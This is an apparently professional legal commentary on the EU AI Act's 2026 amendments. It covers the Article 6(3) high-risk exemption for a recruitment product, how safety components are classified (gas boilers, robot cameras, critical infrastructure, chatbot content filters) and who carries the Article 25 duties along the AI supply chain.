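The company that sells the recruitment product can apply these tests to its components, starting with the ranking model. The model scores and ranks applicants, which is more than a narrow procedural task, and it evaluates each applicant's suitability, which is more than preparation. It does not improve finished human work or check past decisions, because nobody has assessed the applicants before it runs.

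The company could have recruiters rank the applicants first and then use the model to look for discrepancies, which would resemble pattern detection. Changing when the model runs would not make the exemption available, because the model would still be predicting how well each applicant would perform at work, which is profiling.

The CV parser turns unstructured data into structured data, which is the first example in recital 53. The European Commission also accepts a system that assigns degrees to standard categories, provided it attaches no value to them. The parser would not qualify for the exemption if it added a field for "quality of university" or estimated how long an applicant was likely to stay in the job. Estimating that would also be profiling, because it predicts a person's behaviour. In the current product, the parser cannot use the exemption because it feeds the ranking model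 and the two are assessed together. The analysis matters if the company sells the parser separately or removes the ranking model.

The duplicate detector performs another task listed in recital 53 and infers nothing about applicants. Its task would stop being procedural if the company changed it to compare two versions of the same CV and keep the stronger one, because it would then be evaluating their content.

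### What a human reviewer changes

The European Commission states in paragraph 70 that a system does not stop being high-risk because a person makes the final decision. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer does not change. For example, a tool for ranking job applicants still has that purpose when a recruiter approves the list. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight removed a system from the category, a provider could escape the high-risk rules by complying with one of them.

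In several of the draft's high-risk examples, a person makes the final decision. Teachers may override a system that recommends the level at which a student should study. Recruiters formally review the results of a background check that labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high" risk. But an employer with many applications may drop the applicants labelled "high" before anyone opens their files.

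Human involvement can still affect whether the exemption applies, because it may show what task the system performs. Under paragraph 71, a provider can cite it as evidence that the task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves finished work. The European Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a system that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant if the official was present and can check the summary. In both cases the official knows or consults the original material and makes the evaluation.

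The recruitment company could use these examples to argue for exempting its half-page summaries of applications. The summaries would be closer to the exempt medical one if recruiters also had to read each application. The company would have to state that requirement in its instructions and design the product around it, for example by opening the full application next to the summary. An advertisement promising that recruiters will "never read another CV" would undo the argument, because sales materials also define the intended purpose. The argument would also be of little use while the product still ranks applicants.

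Even without the ranking model, the company would be taking a risk. A medical report usually concerns one claim that an official has to decide, while a recruiter works through many applications and may rely on the summaries alone. An authority could reasonably question whether anyone would use the product as the instructions describe.

### Recording and registering an exemption

A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, explain why the system has a listed use, identify the condition that applies and the reasons for it, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. For the duplicate detector, these four entries might read as follows:

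- Intended purpose: marking exact copies of files submitted for the same vacancy, so that an administrator can check them.
- Listed use: recruitment, because the system processes job applications.
- Condition: narrow procedural task, because it compares files and does not score, hide or delete any application.
- Profiling: none, because it draws no conclusions about applicants.

The company would be wise to explain in the assessment why it considers the detector separable from the ranking model. It should also keep screenshots and sales materials from the same date, since the assessment depends on what the company said about the product at the time. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment at any point.

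Registration remains mandatory after the 2026 amendments, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in its summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have abolished it for exempted systems, but the final Digital Omnibus left Article 6(3) and 6(4) unchanged. In recital 22, the European Union's lawmakers call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, while reducing the information that providers have to enter. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy exempted systems to look them up in the database. An employer considering the CV parser could check there whether its supplier has claimed the exemption.

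If an authority suspects that a provider has classified a system wrongly, Article 80 lets it evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine under Article 99, while one that made an honest mistake faces a fine only if it doesn't correct the mistake within a set period. A dated assessment that gives the provider's reasons for the classification is the best evidence that a mistake was honest. As adopted in 2024, Article 99 allows fines for breaches of a provider's obligations of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

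### The dispute over the narrow reading

The European Commission says the four conditions "must be interpreted narrowly" because Article 6(3) is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, and EU courts generally read exceptions strictly. Businesses that want a wider exemption can dispute the result.

The critics' best legal argument is that meeting any one of the conditions in Article 6(3) is sufficient for the exemption. The European Commission accepts this and says that no separate risk assessment is necessary. But it adds that providers must interpret each condition in light of the article's opening words, which refer to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Critics can fairly object that this reintroduces a second test. A system might perform a plainly preparatory task and still lose the exemption because the person who decides relies on it heavily.

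The Commission's argument is more convincing, but only for borderline cases. The article itself refers to material influence, and "preparatory" has no clear limit without that reference, since almost any analysis prepares for some decision. For tasks that the recitals name, such as detecting duplicates, the purpose of the exemption is already clear, and an authority should not need to examine influence separately.

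The consequences of a mistake also favour caution. Once a system is exempt, neither its provider nor its deployers have to meet any of the high-risk duties for it, including logging, accuracy and human oversight. If the exemption was wrong, an applicant harmed by the system may never learn that it played a part. Wrongly classifying a harmless system as high-risk wastes money, and the expense could lead a small developer to abandon the product, but the developer at least knows about the problem and can challenge it.

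The draft's examples are less strict than its general statements. The European Commission exempts systems that summarise medical reports and systems that calculate average grades, even though the summary can shape a decision on benefits and the average can settle a student's result. Not all business lawyers have been hostile to the draft. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a commentary by an Irish law firm, calls it "the rigorous interpretive guidance industry has been asking for". Providers would gain more from further examples like the medical summary and the average grade, especially for summaries in recruitment, than from a general instruction to read the conditions more generously.

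### How consistently providers classify systems

The classification rules work only if different people reach the same answer about the same system. In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI tested 106 AI systems used in companies against the Act as then proposed. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, and could not decide on the other 40 percent. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the test predates both the agreement on the four conditions of Article 6(3) and the examples that explain them. The test also measured how often a single team was unsure, not how often two providers would disagree.

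The draft guidelines should settle many of the cases that were unclear in 2023, but they also show how easily careful readers can disagree about which condition for exemption applies. In its education examples, the European Commission exempts two systems that do much the same work, extracting and organising information from applications, but classes one's task as preparatory and the other's as narrow procedural. In recruitment, it says a CV organiser performs a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. These differences don't change the outcome, since either condition is enough and the draft accepts that both can apply. But the provider has to name the condition it relies on in its written assessment, so it should name both where a task is both procedural and preparatory.

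Disagreements about profiling or material influence are more serious because they can change the classification. A provider can look for them by asking two people to classify the system separately from the same description and sales materials, then comparing their reasons as well as their answers. If one treats the summaries as preparation and the other treats them as evaluation, the product description is probably too vague for an authority as well.

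## Deciding whether a component is a safety component

The recruitment product has no safety component, because a wrong ranking harms an applicant's career rather than anyone's health or property. The concept matters for boilers, lifts, robots and toys under the product route in Article 6(1), and for power grids and other critical infrastructure under Annex III.

Some AI systems are themselves regulated products, such as software that medical device law treats as a device. The European Commission describes a system this way when it is sold independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under an Annex I law. The provider can then skip deciding whether the system is a safety component and check whether that law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

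### The amended definition

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function" for it, or whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Both criteria date from 2024. In July 2026, EU lawmakers explained the first by adding that a component has a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property.

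The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems whose only use is for convenience, quality control, automation, helping users, improving performance or making a service more efficient, as long as that use has nothing to do with safety. However, under Article 6(1b), systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety shall qualify as safety components" regardless of their purpose.

According to recital 7, the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The change is smaller than this suggests, because a convenience feature whose failure could injure someone was a safety component before and still is. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), an official summary, says only that products whose AI just assists users or optimises performance "will not automatically face high-risk obligations"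 if a failure poses no health or safety risk.

The draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the Act's 2024 wording, but most of their examples are still correct. Paragraph 37 explains a safety function in almost the same words that lawmakers later put into the Act. The examples that need correcting concern radio equipment, machinery and critical infrastructure.

The Act's definition applies even if a product law defines safety components differently. It also applies whether the manufacturer builds the AI system into the product or supplies it later as an update, an add-on or a remote service.

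### Testing for a safety function

Whether a component has a safety function depends on what its provider intends, so the evidence is in the instructions, technical documentation and promotional materials. The European Commission's examples of components with a safety function include a system that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown, and one that keeps a train within speed limits to prevent collisions.

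A component can qualify as a safety component without dealing with the danger directly. A system that detects worn parts can qualify if missed maintenance could injure someone, and so can one that supervises another safety system. But being inside a regulated product isn't enough. Software that checks bills or monitors service quality has no safety function.

A provider's sales materials can be enough to make a component a safety component. If a company advertises a parking assistant as a way to avoid hitting children, it has given the assistant a safety function, even if its engineers regard the feature as a convenience. The exclusion in Article 6(1a) would not apply, because it covers only systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety.

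### Testing for dangerous failure

A component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure is dangerous, even if the provider's documents never mention safety. The evidence for this is the system's architecture and a failure analysis, which lists how each part could fail and what would happen next. The European Commission counts wrong outputs, loss of function, drifting performance and late responses as failures. The cause may be a programming error or something external, such as an input in an unexpected format.

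A failure endangers people or property if it increases a hazard, for instance by keeping a product in an unsafe state or blocking a protective response. Danger to people includes harm to mental health, including psychological trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to do ordinary activities. Financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience do not count as danger.

In the following examples from the draft, the provider has no safety purpose in mind, so the result depends on the consequences of failure:

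| Component | Provider's purpose | What a failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift door controller | Efficient operation | Injure a passenger | Yes |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Steer the car into a collision | Yes |
| Targeting system for a crop sprayer | Using fewer chemicals | Spray people nearby | Yes |
| Music recommender in a toy | Entertainment | Play an unwanted song | No |
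| Irrigation planner on a farm robot | Better use of water | Water the crops badly | No |

The draft is less clear about how likely the danger has to be. It refers to failures that "could" endanger people but also says that a theoretical possibility is not enough. Article 6(1b) uses "would", which is best read as referring to what follows from a failure, not how often failures occur. A lift door controller that hardly ever fails is still a safety component if its failure would crush someone's hand. A provider can reasonably disregard a danger that requires a chain of events that could not happen in the product as built.

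### Two AI systems in a gas boiler

The European Commission compares two AI systems for home heating. One optimises combustion in a gas appliance, such as a boiler, and the other learns the household's habits and schedules the heating. Both are meant to save energy, so neither has a safety function.

The combustion optimiser is nevertheless a safety component if the boiler's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Gas that burns with too little air produces carbon monoxide, so an optimiser that controls the air supply could poison the household by supplying too little.

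The manufacturer can influence the result through the design. Suppose a separate device, which the optimiser cannot override, cuts off the gas before carbon monoxide builds up. A wrong setting would then leave the house without heating but would not poison anyone with carbon monoxide. If a wrong setting could not endanger anyone through fire or explosion either, the manufacturer could argue that the optimiser is not a safety component.

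That argument would not hold if the optimiser and the cut-off used the same sensor, because one faulty reading could make both fail. The failure analysis must therefore cover faults the two devices share. The manufacturer should also test the cut-off with the optimiser deliberately misconfigured, since the draft's discussion of gas appliances does not specify how much protection is enough.

The heating scheduler is not a safety component if its failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills. The same function could be a safety component in a product for frail people, for whom a cold home is dangerous. The European Commission warns that some thermostats, smart door locks and child locks may be safety components, particularly where children or vulnerable people use the product.

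Damage to property alone is a harder case. If the scheduler turned off the heating during a hard frost, the pipes might burst without hurting anyone. Danger to property is enough under Article 3(14). But Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for convenience, and Article 6(1b) restores only those that would endanger "health and safety", without mentioning property.

A literal reading of those two paragraphs excludes the scheduler. Recital 7 supports including it, because it describes the intended scope as systems that could harm people or property. The literal reading is defensible because Article 6(1b) is binding and the recital is not, but a manufacturer that relies on that reading should record its reasons.

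### Whether the product requires a third-party assessment

A safety component makes an AI system high-risk by the product route only if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The product law determines whether it does. Many EU product laws take their assessment procedures from a common set, called modules A to H. Under module A, also called internal control, the manufacturer assesses its own product. The EU's guide to its product rules describes this module as suitable for simple products that pose a low risk to the public. Most of the other modules involve a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Under module B, for example, a notified body examines the design.

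Under the new Article 6(1c), an assessment does not count towards high-risk classification if a product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This affects the draft's example of a smart thermostat under radio equipment law. The European Commission considers the thermostat a safety component if its failure could endanger health, which is still correct. But according to a footnote in the draft, manufacturers may assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without having to apply harmonised standards. If no other product law applies, the thermostat would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if its failure could endanger health.

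Toy and machinery law lets manufacturers of certain products use internal control instead of a notified body, but only if they apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant health and safety requirements. In paragraphs 56 to 59, the European Commission considers that choosing internal control does not remove the high-risk label. The law has already singled out the product for closer scrutiny because of its risks, and the Commission treats internal control with mandatory standards as equivalent to a third-party assessment.

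The objection to the Commission's reading is that it is too broad. Article 6(1) refers to a product that is "required" to undergo third-party assessment, and a company that can lawfully sell a toy without contacting a notified body is not required to use one. Lawmakers could have added equivalent procedures to the condition but did not. The Commission's reading also classifies AI components as high-risk even when the manufacturer has applied every relevant safety standard.

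That objection was stronger before the 2026 amendments. Under the amended Article 43(3), high-risk classification does not affect a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure, including any option to rely on harmonised standards. This rule would have little purpose if having that option kept the product out of the high-risk category. Recital 15 of the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation supports the same conclusion, because it says a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect whether the AI system in a toy is high-risk.

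The Commission therefore probably reaches the right result for toys and machinery. Its reference to "equivalent mechanisms" is broader than necessary, since it could cover a product law that never requires a notified body.

Manufacturers may have little choice of procedure at first. Article 43(3) allows internal control only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards covering all the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The manufacturer can instead apply common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt. EN 18286, the only standard in place by October 2026, does not meet this condition because it covers quality management, a Section 3 requirement.

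If the missing standards or specifications are not ready when the rules for products begin in August 2028, a toymaker that currently assesses its own products could need a notified body once it adds an AI safety component. Lawmakers say in recital 20 that Article 6(1) should not automatically lead to this, but late standards could have that effect.

Notified bodies already working under the product laws in Section A of Annex I can assess compliance with the AI requirements if an authority has checked their competence and independence against certain rules in the Act. They must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028.

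### What the machinery change means for a robot's camera

Annex I has two sections, and the high-risk requirements apply directly only to products under the laws in Section A, which include toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. Section B covers cars, trains and aircraft, among others. Under Article 2(2), little more than the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and the Act's final provisions apply to these products. A lane assistance system can therefore be high-risk even though its manufacturer does not have to follow the Act's requirements directly.

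Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B to reduce overlapping rules. The European Commission's draft, which predates the move, describes a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and slows or stops the robot. The system is still a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, and it remains high-risk under Article 6(1) if machinery law requires third-party assessment for that kind of product.

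The manufacturer's duties will come from machinery law, in which the Commission must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a robot maker can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that it meets these requirements.

EU lawmakers left Article 26, which covers deployers, out of the provisions to be reflected in machinery law. The robot maker will have to design the vision system so that people can oversee it, but the AI Act will not require the factory to assign competent people to do so. Workplace safety law may still require supervision, but because the AI Act will not, the robot maker should explain in its instructions who needs to watch the system and what they need to know.

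Two cameras on the same robot may be classified differently. If a camera checks finished furniture for scratches, Article 6(1a) excludes it, provided that a mistake would only let a scratched table through. Checking brake discs for cracks is also quality control, but it concerns safety, so the exclusion does not apply. To decide whether that camera is a safety component, the manufacturer has to consider the purpose of the inspection and the consequences of missing a crack.

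### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This classification does not depend on third-party assessment. The European Commission adds its own condition that the system must be for use by an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the EU's law on the resilience of essential services.

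This condition is awkward for providers because they have to classify a system before selling it and may not know which customers are critical entities. The European Commission points out that a customer can demand compliance in its contract without revealing its status, and that a provider can choose to comply in any case. A company selling pressure monitors to waterworks should decide whether it intends to supply critical operators and state its decision in its documentation.

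Under paragraph 184 of the draft, a component counts as a safety component only if it has one of six protective functions. Examples include fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre, monitoring water pressure and detecting heavy objects on weak bridges. Forecasting electricity demand and managing repair requests are outside the listed use.

This part of the draft is the hardest to reconcile with the amended Act. Paragraph 184 would exclude a system without a protective function even if its failure could injure people, whereas such a system qualifies under Article 6(1b). The Commission can cite recital 55, which describes safety components in critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and property, but Article 6(1b) takes precedence.

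The European Commission's draft includes the example of a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but it doesn't count the system as a safety component because it sees no direct link to harm. A provider should now examine that link in a failure analysis instead of relying on the example.

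The European Commission also asks whether a backup system would prevent the harm. It does not treat a tool that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines as a safety component, partly because separate safety systems keep working. A backup is good evidence that a failure would not endanger anyone, but it does not change the tool's purpose. A tool whose provider sells it to prevent explosions has a safety function under the amended Article 3(14), even with a backup.

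Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile with one another. The listed use covers a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not one that detects anomalies for an operator to check. The draft excludes merely supportive or informational systems, yet it includes a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers and passengers. Providers of similar tools should base their classification on Article 3(14) and use the examples only as supporting evidence.

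Parts used solely for cybersecurity are excluded from this listed use, also on the basis of recital 55. The European Commission gives the examples of decoy systems that attract attackers and a monitor that watches a grid's communication network and alerts security staff. A system that detects intruders but also shuts down an overheating transformer is not used solely for cybersecurity.

The exclusion for cybersecurity components does not extend to the product route in Article 6(1), where the European Commission considers that such a component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. Software that blocks unauthorised commands to an insulin pump is a plausible example, since a missed attack could lead to an overdose. For critical infrastructure, the exclusion is weakest where a cybersecurity failure would endanger people, because Article 6(1b) makes no exception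 for cybersecurity.

### Content filters on chatbots

Suppose a company adds a filter to its general chatbot to block instructions for self-harm. The filter is a component of an AI system, and its purpose is to prevent a risk to health, so it appears to meet the definition in Article 3(14).

This does not make the chatbot high-risk, because Article 3(14) only defines "safety component". Under Article 6(1), a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by an Annex I law and requires third-party assessment. Under Annex III, it is high-risk only if it is used in critical infrastructure. A general chatbot on a website fits neither description. It could still be high-risk because of another use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, but the filter would not be the reason.

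The result can change if a manufacturer puts the chatbot in a talking toy, because toy law is in Section A of Annex I. A filter that protects children from serious physical or psychological harm would be a safety component of the toy, and it would be high-risk if toy law required third-party assessment. If the manufacturer removed the filter, the language model could itself qualify as a safety component, because its failure might result in it telling a child to do something dangerous.

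A content filter can also help an image generator comply with the Act's bans without making it high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited the sale of AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists content filtering as one possible safeguard.

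## Who carries the duties when components come from different suppliers

The recruitment company might rent its language model, buy its parser and write only the ranking model itself. It would still have all of a provider's duties for the whole system, because it sells the product under its own name. Article 25 covers what happens when another company changes a system that is already on sale, and what help a provider can expect from its suppliers. The *Article 25* page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The article applies from the same dates as the other high-risk duties.

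### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

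A staffing agency that sells the ranking tool as its own product is therefore the provider, even if it has never seen the code. The rebranding rule lets contracts allocate the duties differently, so the agency can arrange for the original company to keep testing and documenting the tool. Article 25 does not specify whether such a contract binds a market surveillance authority. Because its name is on the product, the agency should expect an authority to approach it and should make sure it can obtain the documentation.

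### When a modification is substantial

Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, such as accuracy and human oversight, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial under Article 43(4).

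Schnurr's paper for the think tank CERRE, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

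Schnurr leaves four smaller changes open. The definition suggests these answers:

- **The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.** This is probably substantial. Recruitment is still the listed use, but the vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs.
- **HR changes the scoring weights in the vendor's settings.** This is not substantial if the vendor's assessment covered that range of settings.
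- **HR retrains the model on the past year's applications.** The answer depends on whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits, since accuracy may shift between demographic groups.
- **The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model.** The vendor is already the provider, but it needs a new assessment if the change affects compliance and was not part of its plan.

A vendor that assesses a wide range of settings and job types does more work at the start but leaves its customers freer to adjust the tool. It should state the permitted range in the instructions, because customers cannot otherwise tell when a change would make them the provider. Schnurr notes that, under the EU's guide to its product rules, a company doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected.

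Updating one component can also cause problems in other systems that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor recalibrates a tool that scores surgical patients' risk, within the limits of its plan. Two other vendors' systems use that score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to raise alarms on the ward, and they may now receive values outside the range for which they were tested. The recruitment company would face the same problem if its parser's supplier changed how the parser recorded foreign degrees, so it should ask for advance notice of updates.

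### What the original provider still owes

When another company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help needed to comply with the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for purposes such as testing and validation.

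The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense only for a system that was not already high-risk, so a company that sells a high-risk ranking tool cannot use the exemption to refuse help to a customer that modifies the tool.

Schnurr asks where such a notice has to appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical blocks. Article 25 specifies neither, but a notice in both the terms of use and the instructions would probably be clear enough. Schnurr also notes that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about a modification. The original provider may therefore not know about the change, so in practice the new provider will have to ask for help.

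### When a product manufacturer is the provider

Article 25(3) deals with high-risk safety components of products covered by Section A of Annex I. Suppose a software firm supplies a high-risk combustion optimiser for a gas boiler. If the optimiser goes on sale with the boiler under the boiler maker's name, the boiler maker is its provider. The same applies if the boiler maker puts the optimiser into service under its own name later, for instance as an update.

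The rule does not cover industrial robots, because lawmakers moved machinery to Section B. They also left Article 25 out of the provisions that the Commission must reflect in machinery law. A robot maker that buys a vision system from another company will therefore have to negotiate for the information it needs without the support of Article 25.

### Agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page shows that these suppliers include those who provide model training, retraining, testing, evaluation and integration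 into software.

The words "AI model" are new. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final law does both, and breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) now carry the same maximum fines as breaches of a provider's obligations.

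Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes what suppliers could provide for each of the provider's duties:

| Provider's duty | What the supplier could provide |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The component's intended purpose, known risks, measures against them and the scope of testing |
| Data quality (Article 10) | The type of data used, quality checks, known gaps and the results of bias tests |
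| Logs (Article 12) | A statement of what the supplier records, and access to relevant logs |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance, conditions that make it worse, vulnerabilities and patches |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Notice of significant changes and newly discovered risks |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Quick answers, and notice of incidents in other products that use the component |

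The supplier should send some of this information, such as notice of an update, without being asked, because the provider may not know to ask. Other information is needed only when the provider requests it, for instance after an incident. A provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, so the agreement should name a contact and set a response time.

A supplier does not have to answer every question. Schnurr reads "necessary" as limiting requests to information the provider needs for a specific duty, and suggests a provider can ask for more when the component influences the system's risks more. The recruitment company could then ask detailed questions about a model that scores applicants, but very few about a calendar service.

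Article 25(4) is harder to apply to longer supply chains. If the recruitment company reaches its model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the model's developer. If an agent calls a search engine at runtime, the search company may not know that it has supplied anything to a high-risk system. Schnurr recommends that each company obtain information from its direct suppliers and pass it on, and that the duty cover only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The first recommendation is practical, but the second narrows the article's text considerably. Recital 88 gives the second some support by referring to inputs that the provider incorporates into its system.

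Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly excluding high-risk uses of their components. This is hard to reconcile with the amended Act, because lawmakers rewrote paragraphs 2 and 4 together and put such a release only in paragraph 2. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to its project. Schnurr presents the views as his own, but large suppliers would benefit from both limits.

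### The open-source exception

Article 25(4) does not apply to those who publicly release tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Under recital 103, developers who charge for a component, or for technical support for it, should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions.

The 2026 amendment made the exception less clear. Lawmakers added "AI model" to the list of supplies that need an agreement, but not to the exception. Under a literal reading, the developer of a free model that only extracts figures from payslips might need an agreement with every provider that uses it. The better reading is that specialised models are still exempt, because the exception refers to components "other than general-purpose AI models", which implies that models are a kind of component.

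### What model providers must document

Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 53(1)(b), which has applied since August 2025. They must give companies that intend to build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
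- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

This documentation describes the model in general. Annex XII does not require it to cover how accurately the model ranks nurses, or whether the model makes more mistakes with foreign CVs. The recruitment company has to test these things itself, and can use the Article 25(4) agreement to obtain anything else it needs.

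Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from supplying this documentation, provided that the weights and certain other information are public and the model does not pose systemic risk. Yet Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement for a general-purpose model, even if it is free. A company that downloads an open-source model will usually have only the licence, which is unlikely to specify any assistance.

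A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a model provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission assumes this if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Adapting a large model to the vocabulary of CVs would normally take far less. If a company crosses the threshold, Recital 109 limits its duties to the modification, so it can add information about its changes and training data to the existing documentation.

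### Three cases

| Case | Provider | Deployer | What the provider needs | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm builds a recruitment tool on a model reached through an interface | The firm | The employer that buys the tool | Model documentation, known failure modes, notice of new versions | Instructions, accuracy figures, known limits |
| An employer configures a general chatbot to rank applicants | Usually the employer | The employer | Technical documentation, known failure modes, access for testing | Instructions that the employer must write for its own recruiters |
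| A contractor builds an open-source parser into its benefits system | The contractor | The benefits agency | The parser's public documentation and the contractor's own test results | Error rates by type of document, and advice on when to check the original |

The firm that built the recruitment tool on a model is the provider under the ordinary definition, because it has developed a new AI system. It does not need to have changed an existing system's intended purpose, since the model is not itself a system. If the firm had built on a complete chatbot system instead, Schnurr would treat it as the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The chatbot's provider would then have to cooperate with the firm under Article 25(2), unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

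The firm's main practical risk is that the developer replaces the model behind the interface, which could suddenly change applicants' scores. The agreement should let the firm stay on a fixed version long enough to test the next one. The firm can log its own requests and the model's replies, but it needs the developer's help to see anything recorded on the developer's servers. The developer needs to know that the model is going into a high-risk system to judge which requests for information are justified.

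Who carries the duties for the chatbot depends on how its provider presents it. If that company promotes the chatbot for hiring, the chatbot is already high-risk, and an employer that uses it as described is only a deployer. If the company consistently excludes hiring, an employer that uses it for hiring anyway changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider. The chatbot company then owes the employer no cooperation under Article 25(2). The employer would have to document and assess a system whose inner workings it cannot examine, so it would do better to buy a product meant for recruitment.

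Many chatbot companies will not say whether their chatbot may be put to high-risk uses. Under paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission could treat that silence as making the chatbot high-risk. Article 25 is an argument against that reading. It expressly covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk when someone else changes their purpose, and it requires the original provider to cooperate. If silence already made such a system high-risk, only systems whose providers had excluded high-risk uses could become high-risk through a later change, and those providers are exempt from cooperating. The duty to cooperate would then hardly ever apply to general-purpose systems.

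It is also uncertain whether casual use can make a deployer a provider. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank applicants themselves but use the company's assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. One employee's question is better seen as a use of the system than as a change to its purpose, but a saved prompt that the whole department uses to score every applicant looks much more like a new purpose. An employer can avoid the uncertainty by deciding in advance which of these uses it allows. Agents are harder to control, because one might compare applicants as a step in a larger task without anyone having decided that it should.

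For the benefits system, the contractor is the provider if it sells the system under its own name. If the agency commissions the system and puts it into service under its own name, the agency is both provider and deployer. The volunteers who maintain the parser are neither, and they don't have to sign an agreement with the contractor. The contractor therefore has to find out for itself how often the parser misreads a handwritten payslip or drops a digit from someone's income. It should also keep a copy of the version it tested, because the volunteers can change the code at any time. If the contractor wants guaranteed fixes, it can pay for support, but a developer that sells support may lose the exception.

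### When a supplier discloses too little

Article 25 does not reduce the provider's duties when a supplier refuses to help. A record of the refusal might lower a fine, since authorities consider the provider's degree of responsibility under Article 99(7), but the system would still not comply.

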